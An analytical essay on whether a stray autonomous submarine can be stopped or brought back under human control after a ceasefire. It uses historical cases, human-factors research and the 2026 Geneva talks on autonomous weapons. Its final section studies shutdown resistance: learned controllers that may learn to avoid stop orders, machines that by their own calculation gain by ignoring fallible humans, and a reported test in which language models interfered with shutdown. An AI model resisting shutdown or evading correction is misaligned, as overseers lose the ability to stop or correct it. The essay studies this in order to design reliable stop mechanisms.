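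A beacon would help both the owner and an enemy find the weapon. A better device would stay silent until it detected a coded sound, then reply. It would need its own battery and receiver so that it still worked if the main receiver had failed. An enemy who learned the code could also trigger the device, and searchers would still have to get close enough for it to detect their signal.

The search is also dangerous for any of the former enemy's warships that might help, because they match the description of the targets the submarine was sent to attack. They should stay away while their officers observe from the owner's ships.

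### The orders to German submarines in May 1945

In May 1945 Germany had to stop a submarine fleet scattered across the Atlantic. More than a hundred boats were still on operations on 8 May, according to Del Ben, who studied how one crew decided to surrender.

The orders came in stages. A partial surrender ended hostilities in the Netherlands, Denmark and north-west Germany at 8 a.m. on 5 May. It covered naval ships "in these areas" (*The German Surrender Documents*), but it was unclear whether this included boats in the open Atlantic. By most accounts, Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz, Hitler's successor, ordered those boats to stop attacking at about the same time. The general surrender, signed early on 7 May, took effect at 11:01 p.m. on 8 May.

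On 8 May the British Admiralty announced that U-boats at sea were to surface, fly a black flag and report their position in plain language to the nearest Allied radio station (Papers Past's *Germany's Navy Surrenders*). They would then travel on the surface to an assigned port (Papers Past's *Surrender of Navy*). This put them in a safe state that other ships could see. Legion Magazine reports that a signal that day also told crews not to sink or destroy their boats, and that Dönitz urged them on 10 May to carry out the instructions.

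U-boats continued to attack after the first deadline. One sank the merchant ship Black Point off Rhode Island on 5 or 6 May, the last Allied ship sunk by a U-boat in American waters, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe*. American ships then sank the submarine, killing its whole crew, so nobody could ask whether they had received an order to stop. The Allies lost two more merchant ships off Scotland on 7 or 8 May, after Germany had signed the general surrender.

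Orders were also hard to take back. On 5 May Dönitz's staff seem to have sent the codeword "Regenbogen" ("Rainbow"), which told crews to scuttle their boats. Dönitz apparently recalled the order within eight minutes, but crews scuttled 87 submarines that day. Of the remaining boats, the Naval History and Heritage Command counts 98 that surrendered in port, 52 that surrendered at sea and four that reached neutral ports in Portugal and South America.

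### The two boats that reached Argentina

U-530 was off New York when the war ended. Its crew told American interrogators that Goliath, Germany's most powerful long-wave station, had gone off the air in mid-April. Reception from another station steadily worsened, and shortwave reception lasted only until the end of the month. The U.S. Navy's *Report on the Interrogation of Prisoners from U-530* (1945) records that the boat then attacked convoys on about 4, 6 and 7 May. It fired eight torpedoes, six of them after the first deadline, and all eight missed. The convoys reported no contact with a submarine, so the Allies might never have learned of the attacks if the crew had not described them.

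After the last attack, the officers decided to leave the area and try to restore radio contact. On 15 or 16 May they picked up an uncoded German signal telling U-boats to surrender intact. They did not fully trust it because it carried an unexpected signature. They soon accepted that Germany's position was hopeless, but most of the crew preferred internment in Argentina to surrendering to the Allies. They threw the five usable torpedoes overboard and entered the port of Mar del Plata on 10 July, 63 days after the surrender took effect.

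U-977 left Norway on 2 May. According to the U.S. Navy's *Report on the Interrogation of Prisoners from U-977* (1945), its captain, Heinz Schaeffer, later said that he had received fragments of signals and suspected an enemy deception. Uncoded orders signed "Allied Committee" strengthened his suspicion, and the boat only occasionally came to a depth where it could receive radio. This account deserves some caution because Schaeffer had an obvious reason to stress his doubts, and the same report describes long discussions on board when the surrender became official on 8 May.

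Sixteen of U-977's crew left in rubber boats near Bergen on 10 May. The other 32 sailed on to Mar del Plata and surrendered on 17 August with ten torpedoes still on board. A telegram from the American ambassador (Braden, 1945) gives the same crew and torpedo numbers. U-977 had covered 7,644 nautical miles in 107 days, an average of 3 knots. The invented submarine moves at the same speed, so the large circle for day 50 is physically realistic.

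### What the crews could do that a machine cannot

U-530's crew noticed that their home stations had gone silent, took this as a reason to stop attacking, and went to find out what had happened. When the surrender signal arrived with the wrong signature, they could weigh it against everything else they knew about the war. An autonomous submarine that checks signatures would reject the same signal and continue its mission, unless its designers had planned for long silences.

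The crews could also choose a safe outcome that nobody had planned. They got rid of torpedoes, avoided ships, found a neutral port and handed over their boats to people who could make the boats safe. Afterwards they could explain where they had been and what they had fired at.

Human judgement did not always help the Allies. Some crews scuttled boats that their commander wanted to save, and two crews took armed submarines across the Atlantic because they feared captivity. Before surrendering, U-530's officers sabotaged its engines by running them without full lubrication and putting battery acid in the oil. A machine has no fear of captivity and would stop as soon as it received a valid order.

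An expiring permission could have done better than U-530's crew in one respect, by disarming the boat sooner. The crew took about a week to decide to do so. If the boat had needed a daily renewal by radio and had last received one on 30 April, a limit of three missed renewals would have disarmed it on 3 May, about a day before its first attack. The dates are approximate, but the limit would almost certainly have prevented the attacks on 6 and 7 May.

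### The American mines off North Vietnam

In 1973, the United States knew where its weapons were and how they worked, but it had to make thousands of them harmless in the waters of a country it had just been fighting.

On 8 May 1972 American aircraft dropped 36 mines in the approaches to Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. The mines armed automatically 72 hours later, and 27 foreign merchant ships stayed in port for the rest of the year. Aircraft dropped thousands more mines over the following months, mostly 500-pound bombs with sensitive magnetic or acoustic fuzes. *Mine Countermeasures*, a 1975 U.S. Naval Institute article by Lieutenant McCoy, gives the total as about 11,000. McCoy was the main technical adviser in the talks with North Vietnam about clearing the mines.

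The planners expected to have to remove the mines, as Hague Convention VIII required, so they chose types that their own forces could sweep. They set most to self-destruct and the rest to become inert after a fixed time. The U.S. Navy's *Damn the Torpedoes*, an official history of mine clearance, quotes an officer as saying that the removal in effect started as the mines were dropped.

In a protocol of 27 January 1973, the United States agreed to make the mines harmless by "removal, permanent deactivation, or destruction". Its task force left the Philippines the next day. On 5 February the task force's commander, Rear Admiral Brian McCauley, met his North Vietnamese counterpart, Colonel Hoang Huu Thai, and minesweepers began work off Haiphong on 6 February, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam*.

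McCauley's force took few risks. Its helicopters towed magnetic devices through the water to set off any live mines, but only after the mines along each track should have expired. A few passes were enough where the force knew that every mine had passed its expiry date, but it planned a fuller sweep where it was unsure.

The helicopters began sweeping on 27 February and at first set off no mines, which newspapers in both countries commented on. On 9 March a camera on a helicopter filmed one mine exploding, the only one the sweep is known to have detonated. There is no exact count of how many mines had become inert before the sweeping began, but all had passed their latest expiry dates by mid-June. McCoy wrote that all of them had destroyed themselves or become inert by the time the operation ended.

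An expiry date does not prove that a mechanism has worked, so the Americans also prepared for duds. *Mine Clearing in North Vietnam* (Scowcroft, 1973), a White House memo from that March, reports that more than 30 disposal specialists were taking part and would advise on each dud. The Americans had already given the North Vietnamese the procedures for making the weapons safe. Sharing such procedures matters because leftover weapons are often found by people who did not make them, though a navy might hesitate to give these secrets to a former enemy.

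The task force also had to convince ships' masters that the Haiphong channel was safe. It filled an old landing ship with foam to keep it afloat if a mine exploded, put a small volunteer crew on deck and sent it through the channel eight times. A similar test would be weaker evidence that an autonomous submarine was no longer a threat, because a ship that crossed the patrol area unharmed might have been too far away or might not have matched the target description.

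President Nixon suspended the operation on 28 February because North Vietnam was delaying the release of American prisoners. American leaders suspended it again from 17 April until June over violations of the wider peace agreement. The mines' timers kept running during both suspensions, so by the time the two sides agreed to resume, the mines could become harmless without anyone's cooperation.

The operation ended on 18 July, close to the original 180-day estimate. It cost nearly $21 million, more than twice as much as laying the mines, and two helicopters were lost. McCoy thought that without timers it would have taken years, with hundreds of passes over each minefield. He also warned that sweeping an unknown type of mine relies on educated guesses, and that an area declared safe could still contain many live mines.

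McCauley thought the designers had "largely accomplished" the clearance when they set the self-destruct times. He warned against drawing general lessons from it, because his force knew the location, type and settings of every mine. The owner of the hypothetical submarine knows its type and settings but not its location. The case is therefore strong evidence for built-in limits, but it is little help in judging whether a navy could find a weapon that moves.

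### Stray drones and mines in the Black Sea

The war between Russia and Ukraine has left weapons drifting in the Black Sea. Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey have neutralised more than 150 mines there, according to MarineLink's *Romania Destroys Drones Drifting Near Offshore Gas Project* (2026). They have also had to deal with stray drones.

In June 2026 the Ukrainian navy reported that it had lost control of one of its naval drones after Russian jamming and that the drone had ended up off Romania. It said it had given the Romanian authorities information to help prevent civilian casualties. But Romanian media reported that someone had brought a naval drone ashore and that it had exploded in the port of Constanța while officials were inspecting it (Butun (2026), in *Ukraine claims drone ended up near Romanian coast after Russian jamming*). Russia denied responsibility. If the reports are right,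 the navy's warning either came too late or was not enough to make the inspection safe.

Romanian forces found another naval drone drifting near the Neptun Alpha drilling platform. An F-16 fighter fired on it with its cannon, and disposal specialists then destroyed it completely. According to Digi24's *Drona maritimă de lângă Neptun Deep*, the analyst H. I. Sutton thought from photographs that it was probably Russian and of a type not identified before. It seemed inert, with gulls sitting on its hull, but the searchers could not rely on its appearance because a drone with a dead engine may still carry a working warhead.

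Most of the other recent cases involve aerial drones that had fallen into the sea:

- On 22 July 2026 РБК-Україна's *ВМС Болгарії "виловили" у Чорному морі невідомий дрон* (2026) reported that a Bulgarian naval patrol had found a drifting drone with a broken wing, and that commanders ordered its destruction.
- On 11 August the crew of a civilian ship saw two drones about 90 nautical miles off Constanța. A coast guard vessel brought disposal divers, who blew them up and took a harmless wing fragment on board, according to CaleaEuropeană.ro's *Două drone aflate în derivă în Marea Neagră*. The Romanians also asked Ukraine whether the drones were its own, and it said they were not.
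- On 16 November InternetUA's *Румунські військові нейтралізують два дрони, які дрейфують у Чорному морі* (2026) reported that a French patrol aircraft had found two more. Romania sent disposal divers to one of them on a minesweeper and specialists to examine the other from a coast guard vessel.

Reported positions go out of date even for objects that only drift. In one Romanian operation, merchant ships had reported floating objects at three locations. Divers recovered a drone fragment on the way to the first but found nothing else in that sector, according to Antena 3's *Trei fragmente de drone au fost recuperate din Marea Neagră*.

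In all these drone cases, people found the object at the surface, often by chance. None involved a submerged weapon that could still move and choose targets. The cases are useful evidence about disposal, and they support a safe state in which a disarmed submarine surfaces. But a navy should not expect a passing ship to notice a submarine that is still working.

### Disabling, recovering and disposing of the submarine

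Finding the submarine removes much of the danger. The owner's ships can follow it, tell other vessels exactly where it is, and reduce the closed area from thousands of square miles to the water within range of its torpedoes. They can also repeat the stop order by sound from nearby, which may work if the submarine has an acoustic receiver that was previously out of range.

If the submarine still does not respond, the navy should use force only if its ships are likely to lose track of the submarine or if other vessels cannot get out of the way. A net or line could foul the propeller and leave the submarine intact, but a crew would have to work close to live torpedoes. A torpedo or explosive charge is safer for the crew, but it may scatter unexploded weapons over the seabed, and the other side could mistake the explosion for a new attack.

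Another country's navy may not know whether it is allowed to fire on an autonomous vessel that does not answer. Nasu and Letts (2020) explain in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* that nobody has settled whether such a vessel is a warship, a torpedo or a mine. The owner can remove much of this doubt by consenting in writing to other navies firing on the vessel, preferably in the ceasefire terms.

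Once the submarine has stopped moving, the reported explosion in Constanța is a good reason not to tow it straight into a harbour. Recovery should take place in a closed area at sea, in this order:

1. The owner gives the recovery team the loading record, the wiring of the firing circuits and the expiry time of every timer.
2. If the submarine is stable and far from shipping, the team waits for those timers to run out.
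3. A remotely operated vehicle inspects the hull, the torpedo tubes and any external weapons for damage.
4. Specialists disconnect the weapons from the submarine's power. If they cannot do this safely, they destroy the weapons where they are.
5. The team removes the remaining weapons and makes each warhead safe before towing the submarine to port.
6. Observers from both sides compare the weapons they have found with the loading record. If the submarine laid mines, the navy then has to clear those separately.

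If the submarine sinks in deep water, recovery may be impractical. The owner should then publish the wreck's position and the number of weapons on board, so that people laying cables or fishing with deep nets can avoid it.

If the navy never finds the submarine, it needs another reason to lift the warning. A mission clock that disconnects the weapons on day 90 gives a much better date for this than the battery, which could last 900 days if the submarine hardly moved. This holds only if the navy tested the clock before launch and the clock's failure rate is low enough for ships to sail through the area again.

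## Whether a human can take back control of a working weapon

Suppose instead that the submarine answers on the day of the ceasefire. It has 60 days of patrol left, and the navy would rather use it than bring it home. The commander wants it to watch a strait, hold its fire and explain why it classed a trawler as a warship. To get this he has to take back control of the submarine, and five conditions must hold:

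- Contact: messages travel in both directions, often enough for a question and an answer.
- A true report: the weapon gives an accurate account of its position, its condition and what it is about to do.
- Understanding: a person can work out from the report how the weapon will behave and what would change that.
- Time: the person can decide and reply before the situation changes.
- Execution: the weapon does what the new instruction says.

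A stop order needs much less.

| Condition | Stop order | New mission: watch the strait and hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | One message to the submarine | A question, a report, an instruction and a confirmation |
| True report | Not needed for stopping, only for proving it afterwards | Position, battery, weapons, current instructions and recent decisions |
| Understanding | Knowing that the fighting should stop | Predicting how the submarine will behave in a new place under new rules |
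| Time | Nobody has to study anything first | Long enough to read the report and plan |
| Execution | One circuit disconnects the weapons | Navigation, sensors and targeting software all follow a different plan |

### The invented case, condition by condition

Contact is the easiest condition to put into numbers. On day 30 the navy asks for a report and the submarine sends one. Officers study it overnight and send a new instruction on day 31, which the submarine confirms. Each message to the submarine has an 80% chance of arriving if the receiver works, and each reply has a 90% chance. That is generous, because the 90% was for a short acknowledgement and a report is longer. Each step depends on the one before, so the chance of completing the exchange by the end of day 31 is:

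0.98 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 51%

A stop order that the navy repeats in the same two windows has a 94% chance of arriving.

A day's delay does little harm if the navy is choosing which strait to watch. But a 40-knot torpedo covers ten nautical miles in 15 minutes, so if the submarine reported that it was about to fire at the trawler, the torpedo would hit long before the next window. So the navy can regain control of the mission but not of an individual attack. It should send the stop order first and negotiate the new mission after the submarine is disarmed, when a slow or garbled exchange can do much less damage.

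The commander can select a mode in which the submarine watches but does not fire only if engineers built and tested that mode before launch. Otherwise, he could send new software, but nobody would have tried it on that vessel at sea.

### When a report is true but misleading

A report that a weapon is disconnected has to be more than correct by luck. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which someone knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. A sensor stuck on "weapons disconnected" fails this test even when the weapons are disconnected, because it would give the same reading if they were connected. Engineers should therefore check before launch that the reading changes when the circuit is connected or disconnected.

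Devitt also wants machines to communicate how confident they are, and to act differently when they are unsure. She gives the example of an armed drone that normally combines its own camera with a human operator's view and outside intelligence. If it has only its camera, that alone may not justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. The hypothetical submarine has no operator's view or outside intelligence for almost the whole patrol.

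A confidence figure that was accurate in wartime can mislead after a ceasefire, because the mix of ships changes. Suppose the submarine's software recognises 95% of warships and mistakes 2% of civilian ships for warships. In wartime, equal numbers of each pass through the area. For every 100 warships and 100 civilian ships, the software correctly labels 95 ships as warships and mislabels two, so about 98% of its "warship" labels are right.

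After the ceasefire, 50 civilian ships pass for every warship. Out of 100 warships and 5,000 civilian ships, the software now labels 95 warships and 100 civilian ships as warships. Fewer than half of its warship labels are right, although nothing on board has changed. If the submarine reports 98% confidence in its label for the trawler, an officer has to know that this figure is based on wartime traffic.

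This is one reason understanding a report is a separate condition from receiving a true one. Another is volume, because nobody can read every sensor measurement from a month at sea. Devitt suggests that a vessel's log could condense uneventful periods and highlight changes, such as a failing sensor, a surprising environment or an encounter with another vessel. She says the Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel, works this way, and that people take over remotely for tasks such as avoiding collisions. The Bluebottle operates at the surface, where contact is much easier than underwater. A submarine's software would also have to select which events to report, and it might have treated the classification of the trawler as routine.

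### How well people resume control from automation

Most experiments on resuming control involve cars. A participant rides in a self-driving vehicle, often while reading or using a phone, until a signal tells them to take over. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they had a device in their hands, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

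Drivers can take the wheel from an automated car sooner than they can steer it well. In *Transition to Manual*, a simulator study, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane after the automation switched off. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave some drivers seven seconds to respond to a hazard and others five. The drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally drove worse.

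Even without urgency, people vary widely in how quickly they take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers resumed control when they felt ready, in traffic that posed no immediate danger, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A system designed around the average driver would leave the slowest drivers without enough time.

These times are a poor guide to how long a naval officer would need. A driver can see the road and has driven for years, while the officer has to picture a distant sea from a short message. The officer also has hours rather than seconds to respond. But like the driver, the officer would probably need longer to control the machine well than to give a first command.

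Older work on attention and skill comes closer to the officer's job. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators on aircraft missed submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and report the rare double steps. Within the first half hour of a two-hour watch, they began to miss more of the double steps. An officer monitoring a submarine that does nothing for weeks has a duller task.

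In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. An officer taking over the submarine would rely almost entirely on this second group of skills.

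Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation usually improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people perform worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as autonomous weapons do by definition.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its crews sat at consoles connected directly to the weapon, so any difficulty in taking back control did not come from a lack of contact with it.

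On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's findings, published in 2004, the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight path matched very broad criteria. The battery sent an identification query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

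The crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the system, but had little practice in spotting false alarms. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The investigators concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft changed course.

On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case they had to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. If this account is right, the weapon worked as instructed, but the people who gave the order did not understand that it would make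 the weapon fire.

In a January 2005 report, the Defense Science Board judged that the Patriot had performed well against its intended targets, with nine successful or probably successful engagements of ballistic missiles. But it criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the crews were fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. A system that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would therefore raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

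The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. This is good advice, but a person who misunderstands the situation can make the same mistake as a computer. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser Gettysburg decided to fire at two F/A-18s over the Red Sea. They shot down one that was returning to its aircraft carrier, and both of its crew members ejected and survived. The navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

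Trust also varies from person to person. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those who knew almost nothing were slightly more inclined to distrust it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were survey respondents, not air-defence crews, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could make an operator's judgement worse.

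### The dispute in Geneva over the capacity to intervene

Governments argued about these conditions, mostly on 1 September 2026, during the last week of the Group of Governmental Experts (31 August to 4 September). Software produced the United Nations transcript, so it is more reliable for each delegation's position than for its exact words.

The chair's draft allowed people to control a weapon directly or indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's expected effects that it would be lawful. Norway's delegate feared that under this wording a decision before activation would always be enough. He said such a decision is sometimes enough, but the duty of constant care requires a new assessment when circumstances change. He supported an Irish proposal that people should still be able to put their judgement into effect while the system operates, and wanted it to mention changing circumstances.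 A ceasefire would clearly be such a change in circumstances.

Pakistan's delegate put the objection more sharply, arguing that the chair's wording would let a state fulfil its duty by deciding in good faith that a weapon would comply, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. He distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. The commander of the invented submarine could carefully repeat the stop order for a month and still lack the capacity to stop the submarine.

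Singapore, speaking before either of them, objected that the Irish proposal seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Its delegate cited air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which people can no longer abort the attack, although an autonomous weapon's own software might still do so.

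Israel wanted to recognise the control that people exercise before use, through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. It objected to any wording that might require a human determination for each use. The ICRC took a position between the two groups. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. She also wanted people both to judge compliance and to act on that judgement.

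The ICRC's August working paper confirms part of this. In it, the ICRC asks states to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. But the paper does not repeat the oral remark about direct control, so that remark should carry less weight than the written position.

Norway had a good answer to Singapore. On its reading, people must be able to apply a judgement to the system whenever the law requires them to make one, but they do not have to be able to intervene at every moment. An air-defence gun can satisfy this even though nobody can veto each shot, because the operator can turn it off before a passenger aircraft passes, or for good when a ceasefire begins.

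Singapore's objection is stronger against the phrase "throughout the operation", which Finland also wanted to delete. Read literally, the phrase would rule out a torpedo that nobody can recall during its 15-minute run. The delegations would have been closer to agreement if they had distinguished a single attack from the whole operation. People often cannot interrupt an attack that takes seconds, but they have plenty of time to reconsider during a 90-day patrol.

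Boulanin and colleagues divide control into limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings, and supervision with the power to intervene. Israel's approach relies mainly on limits on the weapon, which is reasonable for a gun that operates for a few minutes in a closed area. But for the submarine, limits fixed on day 0 reflect only what the commander knew then.

An expiring permission would partly satisfy both groups. Designers build it in before launch, as Israel prefers, and it does not require constant supervision. People can still exercise judgement later, because the navy can end the attacks by withholding the renewal. Norway might still object to the delay of up to three days. The mechanism can also only stop the submarine, so nobody could use it to send the submarine to watch a strait.

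On 3 September, India reported a provisional understanding on the paragraphs about the human role, according to the United Nations transcript. Norway said it could probably support the package, but that any further weakening would make support difficult.

The chair's summary of the adopted report, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not mention a capacity to give effect to judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not mention it either, and says only that the report affirms the need for human control and judgement. We would need to check the report itself to know whether it kept the Irish idea.

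The condition that people understand the weapon was also weakened. On 2 September Australia's delegate argued that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Britain's delegate wanted explanations for the people who decide on a weapon's development and use (United Nations transcript). But the final report drops all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch, which blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text.

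The chair said that the report still requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Both accounts can be right. A general duty to understand effects still helps a commander decide whether to launch, but it does not clearly require an engineer to make the submarine record why it classed a trawler as a warship. Without that record, nobody can answer the commander's question on day 30.

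### What a learned controller adds

Engineers can write the rules that choose a weapon's actions, or they can train software to choose them, using examples or rewards for good results. Software trained this way is called a learned controller. It may recognise ships better than written rules would, but nobody has a list of the rules it follows. Its reports are therefore harder to interpret, and it is harder to predict how it will carry out an instruction that differs from its training. If training rewards it for completing missions, it may also learn to avoid orders to stop, because they would count as failures.

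*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, examines when a machine would have a reason to accept being switched off. The machine in their model is designed to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with a probability of 0.6 and −20 with a probability of 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the machine has only the probabilities.

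- If the machine acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers, a human who is always right allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine does best by letting a human decide whether to switch it off, because the human's decision contains information the machine lacks. If U is the unknown value of the machine's action, deferring to the human is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. A machine that is certain about U gains nothing by deferring.

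The result depends on whether the human is right and whether the answer arrives. In the next table, the human chooses wrongly with the stated probability, whether the action is good or bad. If no answer arrives, the machine does nothing.

| Situation | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance that the action is good, human always right | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| The same, but the human is wrong 20% of the time | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
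| The same, but the human is wrong half the time | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| The same, but no contact | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% chance that the action is good, human always right | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| The same, but the human is wrong 20% of the time | 7 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 90% chance, human always right, but only three answers in four arrive | 7 | 0 | 6.75 |

Without contact, deferring is no better than switching off, because the human's knowledge never reaches the machine. The last two rows are more worrying for a weapon because they show that a fairly confident machine does better, by its own calculation, if it ignores a human who makes mistakes or is hard to reach. On day 30 the submarine may be very confident that its navy wants enemy warships sunk, because this was true when it last had contact.

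*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine does. It finds that a machine may then avoid being switched off even when it shares the human's goals and the human reasons perfectly. Allowing limited communication between them can even make the machine defer less. In the invented case, only the submarine knows which ships are nearby, and only the navy knows that the fighting has stopped. The navy's information should decide whether the submarine attacks, however good the submarine's sonar is.

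*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses a different problem, what a machine learns from repeated interruptions. In its example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside. The robot may learn to expect less reward from going outside and stay indoors, although its owner never wanted that.

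"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines a machine as safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to behave as if the interruptions would never happen. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of the best available next action, already has this property under the paper's conditions. Another method, Sarsa, needs a small change to gain it, because Sarsa learns from the actions the machine takes, including forced ones. The proof concerns a machine that keeps learning through many interruptions. It would help engineers who stop an autonomous submarine hundreds of times in training, but it does not guarantee what the submarine will do the first time it receives a real stop order at sea.

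*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, sets a higher standard. A corrigible machine cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even if its original goals give it a reason to resist. It does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs its safety mechanisms, or at least reports that they have broken, and makes sure that any machines it builds can be corrected too.

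The paper examines one way to achieve this, which is to make the machine indifferent to the shutdown button. Suppose the machine gets 10 points for finishing a mission and none for shutting down. It then has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If its designers add 10 points for a shutdown, it gains nothing by preventing or causing one. With 11 points for a shutdown, it would try to get the button pressed.

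A weakness of indifference is that a submarine designed this way has no reason to spend energy repairing the receiver for its stop orders. It might even disconnect the receiver to save power if that helped the mission slightly. The paper found no design that met all of its requirements. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models had interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, so the problem is no longer purely theoretical.

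A designer can avoid much of this difficulty if the aim is only to stop the submarine. The receiver and the circuit that disconnects the weapons can work without the learned controller, so stopping the submarine does not depend on how the controller ranks the order against its mission. The controller must also be unable to switch off the receiver or skip a listening window. A commander who wants to assign a new mission cannot bypass the controller in this way, because it steers the submarine and interprets its sensors, and it must do both well while the submarine watches the strait.
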